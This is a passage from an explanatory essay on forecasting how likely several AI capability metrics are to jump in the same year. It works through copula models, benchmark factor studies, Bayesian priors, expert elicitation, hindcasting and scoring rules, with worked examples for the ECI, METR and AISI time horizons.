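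If many benchmarks are all equally correlated with one another, the first component's share of the variance roughly equals that correlation. A first component that explains half the variance therefore implies a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, a Gaussian copula gives a 1.2% chance that two benchmarks jump together when each has a 5% chance of jumping. But this would be a poor way to estimate joint jumps, partly because of where the factor comes from.

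Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because developers fund work on all the abilities their customers want. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

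Joint jumps would differ between the worlds. In the deep world, a sudden advance in the underlying ability is a shared shock, so chi should be high. It would still be below 1, partly because benchmarks respond to ability only over a limited range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models each score as an S-shaped curve that is flat when the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for the AI model. A leap in ability could therefore cause a jump on a benchmark of medium difficulty but no change on one that every model still fails.

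In the contingent world, there is no reason to expect a breakthrough on one task to help with the next. Metrics could still jump together if a developer released several separate improvements in one model, or if a surge in spending paid for progress on everything. The more obvious shared risk is a shortage of money, which would slow every metric at once. The Clayton copula describes this pattern, in which metrics stall together but jump separately.

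Epoch AI sees the second component as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on long coding tasks and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, but it leaves the question open because the resulting skills could still carry over to other tasks.

### Studies that question the factor

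The factor may mostly reflect release dates, as may the rank correlations between benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tested this on five benchmarks, using the 19 models that had scores on all of them. The first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then removed a straight-line trend over release dates from each benchmark's scores. The first component still explained 77% of the remaining variance, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell only from 0.82 to 0.71.

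This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring dependence between surprises, and it suggests that the common factor is more than a shared trend. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.71 would give a joint probability of about 2% at the 5% level. But the residuals are differences between models rather than between years. A small, cheap model will be below the trend on every benchmark, which raises the correlation without showing that the best scores jump together.

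Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. If this is right, joint jumps should be less likely now than the full record suggests. Krakauer calls the results provisional, though, and four models are a very small sample for comparing four benchmarks. When he added models one at a time without dropping the old ones, the share of variance explained fell only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%.

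After removing the general factor, Krakauer also found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. This negative average is not evidence of specialisation, because removing the factor from five benchmarks with nearly equal weights forces what remains to add up to about zero for each model. That alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The differences between individual pairs may still be informative.

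Others doubt that the factor is an ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded from OpenLLM Leaderboard results that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. A statistical model that separated size from ability fitted the data better and removed this factor. The result may not apply directly to the best AI models in each period, which probably differ less in size than the models on a whole leaderboard.

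Kearns's reading would still be useful to a forecaster. If scale is what moves the metrics together, the shared shock to watch for is an unusually large increase in the scale of training, which might be visible before the scores are. The forecaster could then use a higher joint probability for years when a model trained at that scale is due.

Epoch AI's index gives each model a single number by assuming a common factor, so it is not separate evidence that one exists. Ho and colleagues call that assumption over-simplified. The index could still help a forecaster recognise a shared change soon after it happens, because in tests on synthetic data their framework reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months.

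Even a perfectly measured factor in scores would not be enough to determine how likely metrics are to jump together. For two metrics with a correlation of r, the first component explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance. In ordinary years, this share is 90% for the earlier pair with separate jumps, although their probability of jumping together is only 0.60%. The shared-shock pair has a higher joint probability, 2.1%, even though its share is 50%, the lowest possible for two metrics. Factor studies mainly measure how metrics behave between jumps, so they are best treated as evidence about which causes exist.

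### Pooling evidence from other technologies

If AI's history is too short, we could borrow from technologies with longer ones. Farmer and Lafond pooled the forecast errors of 53 technologies by putting them on a common scale. We could study joint jumps by pooling pairs of technologies in a similar way. We would convert each cost series to surprises, find the years in which one technology in a pair had a surprise among its best 5%, and record how often the other did too. The share across all pairs would estimate chi(0.95) for a typical pair.

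This sounds like a great deal of data. Thirty technologies form 435 pairs, and with twenty years of history that makes 8,700 pair-years. But the pairs overlap in two ways: each technology belongs to 29 of them, and all of them cover the same twenty years. If the results for any two pairs in the same year have a correlation of r, then N pairs contain about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

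independent ones. With r at 0.05, the 435 pairs are worth about 19. With r at 0.2, they are worth about 5, and no number of extra technologies could raise this above 1/r, which is also 5. The 8,700 pair-years then shrink to about 100, which would contain roughly five jumps. The standard error for a chi of 0.4 would be about 0.22, too large to be of much help.

Rare shocks make the problem worse. If a shared shock has a 2% chance each year, there is a 67% chance that a twenty-year period contains none. Data from that period would then include no example of the shock, however many pairs were observed. Adding decades is therefore better than adding technologies, although older decades may be less relevant to AI.

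Pooling also requires deciding which pairs are alike. Solar panels and wind turbines may share few methods, whereas two benchmarks for the same AI models share nearly everything. The studies closest to this question offer some guidance, although they do not measure joint jumps.

Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, examined how to divide investment between two technologies whose costs fall as people produce more of them. Each cost is also subject to random shocks, which the main analysis treats as independent. They then relaxed this assumption, noting that the same innovation might make both technologies cheaper. If the shocks on the logarithmic scale are normal with correlation ρ and standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, the covariance of the two costs is the product of their expected values multiplied by

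e^(ρ × σ_A × σ_B) − 1.

A positive correlation reduced the benefit of spreading investment across both technologies, as it does with shares. But Way and colleagues chose the correlation to see its effect and did not estimate it from data. Their shocks are also jointly normal, so lambda is zero by assumption. Forecasters can use the paper's mechanism for correlated shocks, but it provides no estimate of the correlation or of lambda.

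Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, analyzed nearly ten million American patents in about 650 fields, going back to 1836. They linked the fields by how often patents in one cite patents in another. Fields that drew on fast-growing fields tended to grow faster, even over a single year. When they rewired the links at random, the relationship disappeared. A year in which all patenting sped up equally could not create this pattern, because the comparison is between fields in the same year.

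They then modelled each field's growth as a constant plus a contribution from the fields it cites. The strength of this contribution, β, is a model coefficient, not a correlation, and was 0.85 for one-year growth and 0.94 for ten-year growth. With a β of 0.85, a field that makes half its citations to itself would grow about 7.4 points faster if all the other fields it cites grew 10 points faster.

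The link was much less useful for near-term forecasts. In one test, Pichler and colleagues predicted the number of patents in each field from the actual growth of the fields it cites. Compared with models that ignore the links, this reduced the average error by about 3 percentage points one year ahead and by as much as 63 points seven years ahead. A relationship that is close over a decade can therefore be weak in any particular year, and a joint jump has to happen within one year.

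Patent counts also don't measure performance, and the study kept the set of fields fixed, which Pichler and colleagues say leaves out the emergence of breakthrough technologies. Such breakthroughs are the most plausible shared shocks. *Forecasting technological progress*, a 2025 review by Lafond, covers a decade of work on performance curves at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford. It cites both studies and a factor analysis of American industrial production by Foerster, Sarte and Watson that separates shocks to single sectors from shocks to the whole economy. Someone with long enough series could try the same separation on technology costs. How technology shocks spread between sectors "remains uncertain", according to *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023).

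The patent results suggest pooling pairs of technologies that draw on the same knowledge, rather than every pair with a long record. Pairs will still differ, so the pooled average should only be a starting point for the AI metrics. Suppose chi(0.95) averaged 0.2 across comparable pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between pairs. (These figures are invented, since nobody seems to have measured them.) The forecaster can treat the AI pair as one more draw from this distribution and then adjust the estimate using the AI record.

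### From a prior to an estimate

The forecaster can make this adjustment with Bayes' rule. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes their belief about chi before seeing the record. They multiply the prior at each value of chi by the probability of the record given that value, then rescale the result to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, their updated belief.

Suppose that the prior is uniform, so that every chi between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Metric A has jumped twice, and B jumped with it once. The probability of this record is proportional to chi × (1 − chi), so the posterior probability that chi is below x works out to

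3x² − 2x³.

This equals 2.5% at x = 0.094 and 97.5% at x = 0.906, so the 95% interval for chi is about 0.09 to 0.91, and the interval for the joint probability is 0.5% to 4.5%. Before any data, the interval for chi was 0.025 to 0.975, so two jumps have narrowed it very little.

A uniform prior on chi has an average of 0.5, which implies a joint probability of 2.5%, ten times the value under independence. A prior that treats every correlation between 0 and 1 in a Gaussian copula as equally likely could equally well be called neutral, but its average chi(0.95) is about 0.3. With so little data, even an analyst who claims to know nothing has to choose between such priors.

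The beta distribution makes it easy to compare priors. It has two parameters, a and b, which act like a imaginary jumps in A that came with a jump in B and b that did not. The uniform prior is the case where both are 1. After k coincidences in n real jumps, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k, and its average is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The invented technology pairs have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.12, which match a beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 8. The table applies this prior, its mirror image (a = 8, b = 2) and the uniform prior to the same record of one coincidence in two jumps.

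| Prior for chi | Average before | Average after | 95% interval after | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.5% to 4.5% |
| Mostly separate causes (2, 8) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.52 | 0.3% to 2.6% |
| Mostly shared causes (8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.94 | 2.4% to 4.7% |

The record moves the mean of each informative prior by only 0.05, so the two means start 0.6 apart and end 0.5 apart. Even if half of all later jumps coincided, the means would not come within 0.1 of each other until A had jumped 50 times, which would take about a thousand years if A has a 5% chance of jumping each year. The narrower intervals in the last two rows come almost entirely from the priors, so a forecaster who publishes one of them without its prior presents an opinion as if it were a measurement.

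### Asking about causes

Since the prior matters so much, it should rest on something that other people can examine. Asking an expert for chi(0.95) directly is unlikely to work well. It is easier to ask what would make metric A jump, how much of the 5% each cause accounts for, and how likely B would be to jump in the same year if that cause were at work. The answers combine into chi by multiplication and addition. Here are some invented ones for a coding metric A and a mathematics metric B:

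| Cause of a jump in A | Share of A's jumps | Chance that B also jumps | Contribution to chi |
|---|---|---|---|
| New general training method | 30% | 60% | 0.180 |
| Unusually large increase in training | 20% | 50% | 0.100 |
| Data or tools made for coding | 35% | 5% | 0.018 |
| Luck or an unnoticed change in the test | 15% | 5% | 0.008 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.305 |

This gives a chi of about 0.3 and a joint probability of 1.5%. If the cause is unrelated to mathematics, B still has its ordinary 5% chance of jumping.

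Two experts who disagree about the total can now find out why. Someone who believes in the deep world might attribute half of A's jumps to the new training method and only 15% to coding data, which raises chi to about 0.42. Someone who believes in the contingent world might say 10% and 55%, which lowers chi to about 0.20. Their joint probabilities are then 2.1% and 1.0%. They differ less than the two theories might suggest because both experts still expect the large training runs to help both metrics.

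The forecaster can also check the answers for consistency by repeating the exercise starting from B. Chi is the same in both directions because both metrics have a 5% chance of jumping, so the result should again be about 0.3. If it is 0.6, at least one of the tables is wrong.

A further check compares the answers with history. In the table, A jumps in 5% of years and new training methods cause 30% of those jumps, so they make A jump in 1.5% of years. If such a method gives each metric a 60% chance of jumping, one must arrive in 2.5% of years, or once every forty years. An expert who expects one every ten years has contradicted themselves, because these methods alone would make A jump in 6% of years. They could resolve this by lowering the 60%, or by counting only exceptional methods and treating most others as part of ordinary progress.

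The forecaster then has to decide how much weight to give the elicited value, for example by asking how many observed jumps would count for as much as the expert's reasoning. If the answer is ten, a chi of 0.3 becomes a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 7. One coincidence in two observed jumps then raises the mean to 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.61, so the joint probability is between 0.5% and 3.1%. An expert who answers a hundred should have a very good argument, because no AI record could provide that much information for centuries.

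Sometimes the uncertainty is mainly about which theory is right, and a single beta distribution does not show this. The forecaster can instead give each theory its own chi and its own probability. Suppose chi is 0.6 in the deep world and 0.15 in the contingent one, and the deep world has a 40% chance of being true. The average chi is then 0.33. One coincidence in two jumps is nearly twice as likely in the deep world, so observing it raises the chance of that world to 56% and the average chi to 0.40. The joint probability rises from about 1.7% to 2.0%.

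Whatever form the prior takes, the forecaster should not count the same event in both the prior and the data. Many people's views about shared causes come from watching progress on several benchmarks speed up after the first reasoning models in 2024. If that episode persuaded an expert that general training methods matter, the expert's prior already reflects it, so the forecaster should leave it out when counting how often the metrics have jumped together.

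## A worked estimate for three AI metrics, and how to check it

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely three AI metrics are to jump in the same calendar year: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, and a time horizon for cybersecurity tasks from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models. Suppose also that each has a 5% chance of jumping in a given year. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured it for these metrics, so the forecaster should also try other values.

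The estimate uses a cybersecurity measure rather than a mathematics one because Epoch AI's mathematics index overlaps with the ECI, whereas its cybersecurity index includes many benchmarks that the ECI does not use. A single mathematics test, such as FrontierMath Tier 4, would not work instead because scores are already too close to the ceiling to jump.

### Setting the thresholds

For the ECI, a forecaster can take an approximate threshold from Epoch AI, which fits a straight line to the models that have set records since September 2024 and gives a range that should contain the next record 90% of the time. For 1 January 2027, the trend value is 170 and the range is 166.2 to 176.4, so the next record would have about a 5% chance of being above 176.4. The fitted models end in June 2026, so this is an extrapolation, and it describes the next record rather than the best model of the year. A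 forecaster could use the same method to get a threshold for a later year.

The cybersecurity threshold is less certain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is about 2.6 doublings a year. If the usual variation is half a doubling, as in the earlier task-length example, the 5% threshold is about 3.4 doublings.

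AISI also found that leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI reasonably takes this as evidence that the trend does not depend on one model, but the range makes a large difference to the chance of crossing a jump threshold. The metric will rise by more than 3.4 doublings in 18% of years if the true doubling time is 4.1 months, but in only 2.5% of years if it is 5.0 months.

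Both time horizons also need longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The current tests might therefore miss a real jump, so a forecast for a future year should name the replacement tests in advance.

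### How many matched periods the real series offer

The forecaster can study dependence only in periods when all three metrics have values. The table shows the number of quarterly increments and complete calendar years, using the ECI values that Epoch AI retrieved on 1 September 2026.

| Metric | Usable period | Quarterly increments | Complete years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | March 2023 to June 2026 | 13 | 2024 and 2025 |
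| METR's time horizon, where it overlaps with the ECI | March 2023 to March 2026 | At most 12 | 2024 and 2025 |
| AISI's cyber horizon | Late 2024 to early 2026 | At most 6 | 2025 |
| All three | Late 2024 to early 2026 | At most 6 | 2025 |

METR's record goes back to 2019, but most of it uses an older set of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the current set, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Re-estimating GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required significant changes to the software that runs the tests. METR also skips some new releases, so a quarter's best model may have no estimate.

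In 2025, the only complete matched year, the ECI rose 12.4 points, from 142.7 to 155.1. This was slightly below the trend of 14 points, so the three metrics did not all jump. One year without a joint jump is very little evidence about how likely one is.

In 2024 the ECI rose by 16.5 points, compared with a trend of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizon also accelerated that October. But the cyber trend starts only late that year, so we can't tell from these series whether all three jumped.

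In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did far better on AISI's cyber tasks than the earlier trend implied. The ECI rose by 3.9 points in the second quarter, close to its usual 3.5, but Epoch AI's table has no value for Mythos Preview. AISI calculates that including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time on METR's tasks only from 4.2 months to 4, although the model is at the limit of what those tasks can measure. Performance on cyber tasks may have jumped by itself, or the other tests may have missed part of a wider advance.

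### The chance that all three jump

Six matched quarters are too few to estimate the dependence, so the forecaster has to assume it. The Clayton, Gaussian and Gumbel copulas below all have a Kendall's tau of 1/3 for every pair of metrics, as in the earlier two-metric comparison.

To get the probability that all three metrics exceed their thresholds, start with 1 and subtract each metric's chance of not jumping. This subtracts the years in which two metrics fail to jump twice, so add the three pairs back, then subtract the probability that none of the three jumps:

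P(all three) = 1 − 3 × 0.95 + 3 × C(0.95, 0.95) − C(0.95, 0.95, 0.95).

For the Gumbel copula, the pair value is 0.92180, as before. The value for all three metrics is 0.95 raised to the power 3^(2/3), or 0.89880. The result is

1 − 2.85 + 2.76541 − 0.89880 = 0.0166, or 1.66%.

For the Clayton copula, the pair value is 0.90476, also as before, and the value for all three is 0.95 / 1.10 = 0.86364. The result is

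1 − 2.85 + 2.71429 − 0.86364 = 0.00065, or 0.065%.

For the Gaussian copula, the probability is the 0.50% given earlier.

The chance that at least two metrics jump follows from the same quantities. Adding the joint probabilities of the three pairs counts a year in which all three jump three times, so the forecaster subtracts that probability twice:

P(at least two) = 3 × P(pair) − 2 × P(all three).

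With the Gumbel copula, this is 3 × 2.18% − 2 × 1.66% = 3.2%.

| Model | A given pair jumps | All three jump | At least two jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25% | 0.0125% | 0.73% |
| Clayton | 0.48% | 0.065% | 1.3% |
| Gaussian | 1.2% | 0.50% | 2.7% |
| Gumbel | 2.2% | 1.66% | 3.2% |
| 2% shared shock | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Complete dependence | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All three metrics are about 26 times as likely to jump together under the Gumbel copula as under the Clayton, but a jump in at least two is only about two and a half times as likely. This is because joint jumps by different pairs of metrics tend to fall in the same years under the Gumbel copula. When two given metrics jump together, the third also jumps about three quarters of the time under the Gumbel copula and about one seventh of the time under the Clayton.

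The shared-shock model shows the same effect more strongly. Apart from complete dependence, it gives the highest chance that all three metrics jump, but it gives a lower chance than the Gaussian copula that at least two jump. Someone who can choose the question would therefore do better to ask whether at least two metrics will jump, because the answer depends much less on the choice of dependence model, which the data cannot determine.

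### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the Gaussian copula with a 5% chance for each metric and a tau of 1/3, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Values tried | All three jump | At least two jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each metric jumps | 2.5% to 10% | 0.16% to 1.6% | 1.1% to 6.6% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.18% to 1.2% | 1.8% to 3.6% |
| Copula | Clayton to Gumbel | 0.065% to 1.66% | 1.3% to 3.2% |

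The choice of copula has the largest effect on the estimated chance that all three metrics jump together. The chance that at least two jump depends most on the chance assumed for a single metric, and varying that assumption over the range tried changes the answer by a factor of six. That range is not extreme, because uncertainty about AISI's trend alone could move the single-metric chance from 2.5% to 18%.

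The effect of the single-metric chance also depends on the copula. Doubling it from 5% to 10% makes a jump in all three metrics seven times as likely with the Clayton copula, three times as likely with the Gaussian and twice as likely with the Gumbel. If a shared shock has a fixed 2% chance, the same doubling only raises the chance of a triple jump from 2.00% to 2.05%, because the extra jumps come from separate causes. A forecaster who believes in shared shocks should therefore focus on estimating the shock's probability, while one who believes in separate causes should focus on the single-metric chances.

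The three metrics can have different chances of jumping. If those chances were 2%, 5% and 10%, the chance that all three jump together would be at most 2%, however strong the dependence.

### Combining the models

To get one figure from the table, the forecaster can give each model a weight, equal to the probability that it is the right description, and take the weighted average of the results. The weights here are a judgement, and others could reasonably choose differently. Independence gets only 5% because the same AI models take all the tests, and their benchmark scores share a common factor. The shared-shock model gets 30% because a new training method could plausibly improve all three metrics at once. Complete dependence gets zero because each metric can clearly move without the others.

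| Model | Weight | Contribution, all three | Contribution, at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 0.001% | 0.04% |
| Clayton | 15% | 0.010% | 0.19% |
| Gaussian | 30% | 0.15% | 0.80% |
| Gumbel | 20% | 0.33% | 0.64% |
| 2% shared shock | 30% | 0.60% | 0.68% |
| Total | 100% | 1.1% | 2.4% |

The Gumbel copula and the shared shock supply 85% of the estimated chance that all three metrics jump, so a critic could change it most by disputing those two. For example, moving 20 percentage points of weight from the shared shock to the Gaussian copula lowers the chance from 1.1% to 0.8%. Someone who thinks that most advances are specific to one task might use weights of 20%, 35%, 30%, 5% and 10%, in the order of the table. Those weights give a 0.46% chance that all three jump and a 1.8% chance that at least two do.

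The single figure needs a range because the models' estimates differ widely. The models from Clayton to the shared shock have 95% of the weight, and their estimates range from 0.065% to 2.0%. Their parameters are also uncertain. Varying tau from 0.2 to 0.5 and the shock's chance from 1% to 4% widens the range to 0.035%–4.0%. For at least two metrics, the same variations give 1.0% to 4.0%.

The forecaster could then report a 1.1% chance that all three metrics jump (range about 0.04% to 4%) and a 2.4% chance that at least two do (range 1% to 4%). The forecaster should state that both estimates assume a 5% chance for each metric. Neither range includes any error in that assumption.

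New data will change the weights slowly unless all three metrics jump in the same year. Ten years without such a joint jump would lower the weight on the shared shock only from 30% to 27%. One year with a joint jump would instead raise it to 55%, and would raise the forecast for later years from 1.1% to 1.7%.

### Hindcasting on other technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by hindcasting, or forecasting past years from the data available at the time. A forecaster can test joint-jump estimates the same way by setting each metric's threshold and calculating the joint probability at the end of each past year, then checking what happened the next year. Data on AI metrics cover too few years for this test, but data on technology costs cover more.

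The 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied have 1,002 years of data in total. Each forecast needs five past changes, so the data allow 684 forecasts one year ahead. At a 5% threshold, these should include about 34 single jumps. Suppose that the technologies could be sorted into groups of three with identical dates and that no technology belonged to two groups. There would then be 228 group-years, and the models would predict these numbers of joint jumps:

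| Model | Expected years when all three jump | Expected years when at least two jump |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| Clayton | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| Gaussian | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Gumbel | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 2% shared shock | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Four or more years in which all three metrics jumped would be good evidence against the Clayton copula, but one or two such years would be consistent with several models. The number of years in which at least two metrics jumped would barely distinguish between the Gaussian, Gumbel and shared-shock models.

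The real data would give worse results than this. The series start and stop at different times, and 73 of the 684 forecasts come from the series for US milk prices. The chemical series would provide many of the matched groups, because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972 and so end together. But some of the chemicals are made from others, as polyethylene is from ethylene. Their costs could jump together because of a shared raw material, which would be little evidence about AI.

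Forming every possible group of three would not help, for the same reason that overlapping pairs add little. Farmer and Lafond used artificial data to judge statistical significance in their hindcasts. One could likewise test a joint hindcast by simulating series under each copula, with the same lengths and gaps as the real data, and comparing the simulated counts of joint jumps with the observed count.

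If the forecaster fits an extreme value distribution to each metric's margin, the software also needs checking. Belzile and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets with an average of 20 observations above the threshold and fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to them with different R packages. One package was biased towards heavy tails, two returned a shape parameter of exactly zero suspiciously often, and some others returned impossible solutions near the edge of the allowed range. An AI record would have far fewer than 20 observations above the threshold. Fitting each margin in two packages takes little effort, and any disagreement between them is a reason to distrust the fitted tail.

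### Scoring a joint forecast

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast after the outcome is known. A good rule is proper, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better under both rules.

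The Brier and logarithmic scores treat rare events very differently. Suppose all three metrics jump, after one forecaster gave this a 1.1% chance and another, assuming independence, gave it 0.0125%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.978 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.5 and 9.0. The logarithmic score is therefore better for detecting a wrong assumption of independence, although a forecast of exactly zero would get an infinite penalty.

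It is also better to score the number of metrics that jump than to score only the rarest outcome. The weighted forecast gives these probabilities:

| Metrics that jump | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 88.4% |
| One | 9.2% |
| Two | 1.3% |
| Three | 1.1% |

The average number of jumps provides a quick check of the table's arithmetic. It must equal three times 5%, or 0.15, however strongly the metrics depend on each other, so a forecast with any other average contains a mistake. Here the average is 0.092 + 2 × 0.013 + 3 × 0.011, or about 0.15.

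Even with the logarithmic score applied to the full table, it would take about 240 years, on average, for the Gumbel copula to become 20 times as likely as the Gaussian, assuming the Gumbel is right. Scoring only whether all three metrics jumped would take about 350 years.

Forecasters can learn faster by scoring the exact surprises with the copula's density, because every year then contributes to the score. But most of that score comes from ordinary years, so a copula can score best and still be wrong about joint jumps. A reasonable compromise is to publish both scores without claiming that either validates the tail.

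### What a reviewer should look for

A reviewer can rarely tell from the outcomes whether a forecast was good, so they have to look for faults in the forecaster's method, most of which leave visible signs.

| Fault | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| Metrics share inputs | The lists of tasks or benchmarks overlap, or the metrics test the same skill |
| An index appears beside its own components | The forecast pairs the ECI with Epoch AI's mathematics or software engineering index |
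| The forecaster chose thresholds after the event | No dated record of the thresholds exists, or one lies just below a value already observed |
| The forecast uses a single copula | One joint probability appears, with no result from another family and no reason for the choice |
| The comparisons use different earlier models | The "before" score is the record on one metric but not on another |
| A metric has no room to jump | Recent scores are close to 100% or beyond the longest task |
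| The range covers only one source of error | The interval comes from a bootstrap or from one model's parameter |

Shared inputs are a concern for the three metrics in this example. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a model that improves only at cybersecurity could raise both time horizons. If the two horizons always jumped together and each had a Gaussian link with the ECI, the chance that at least two metrics jump would rise from 2.7% to 5%, and the chance that all three jump would rise from 0.50% to 1.2%. The forecaster could remove the cybersecurity tasks from METR's data and recalculate the horizon, or treat the two horizons as one metric.

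Choosing thresholds after seeing the data can cause a similar error. If a forecaster lowers the thresholds so that each metric has a 10% chance of crossing its own, the chance that all three cross rises from 0.50% to 1.6% under the Gaussian model. If the forecaster still reports 0.50%, an event described as once in 200 years would happen about once in 64 years.

Mismatched comparisons are harder to notice because each number can be correct. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Anthropic's Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, which scored about 75% on Tier 4. On the ECI, Fable 5 was 3.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 but only 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, the previous record holder. A forecaster who used GPT-5.5 as the baseline for both metrics would overstate the ECI increment almost fivefold. The reviewer should ask which model produced each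 earlier value and when that model was released.
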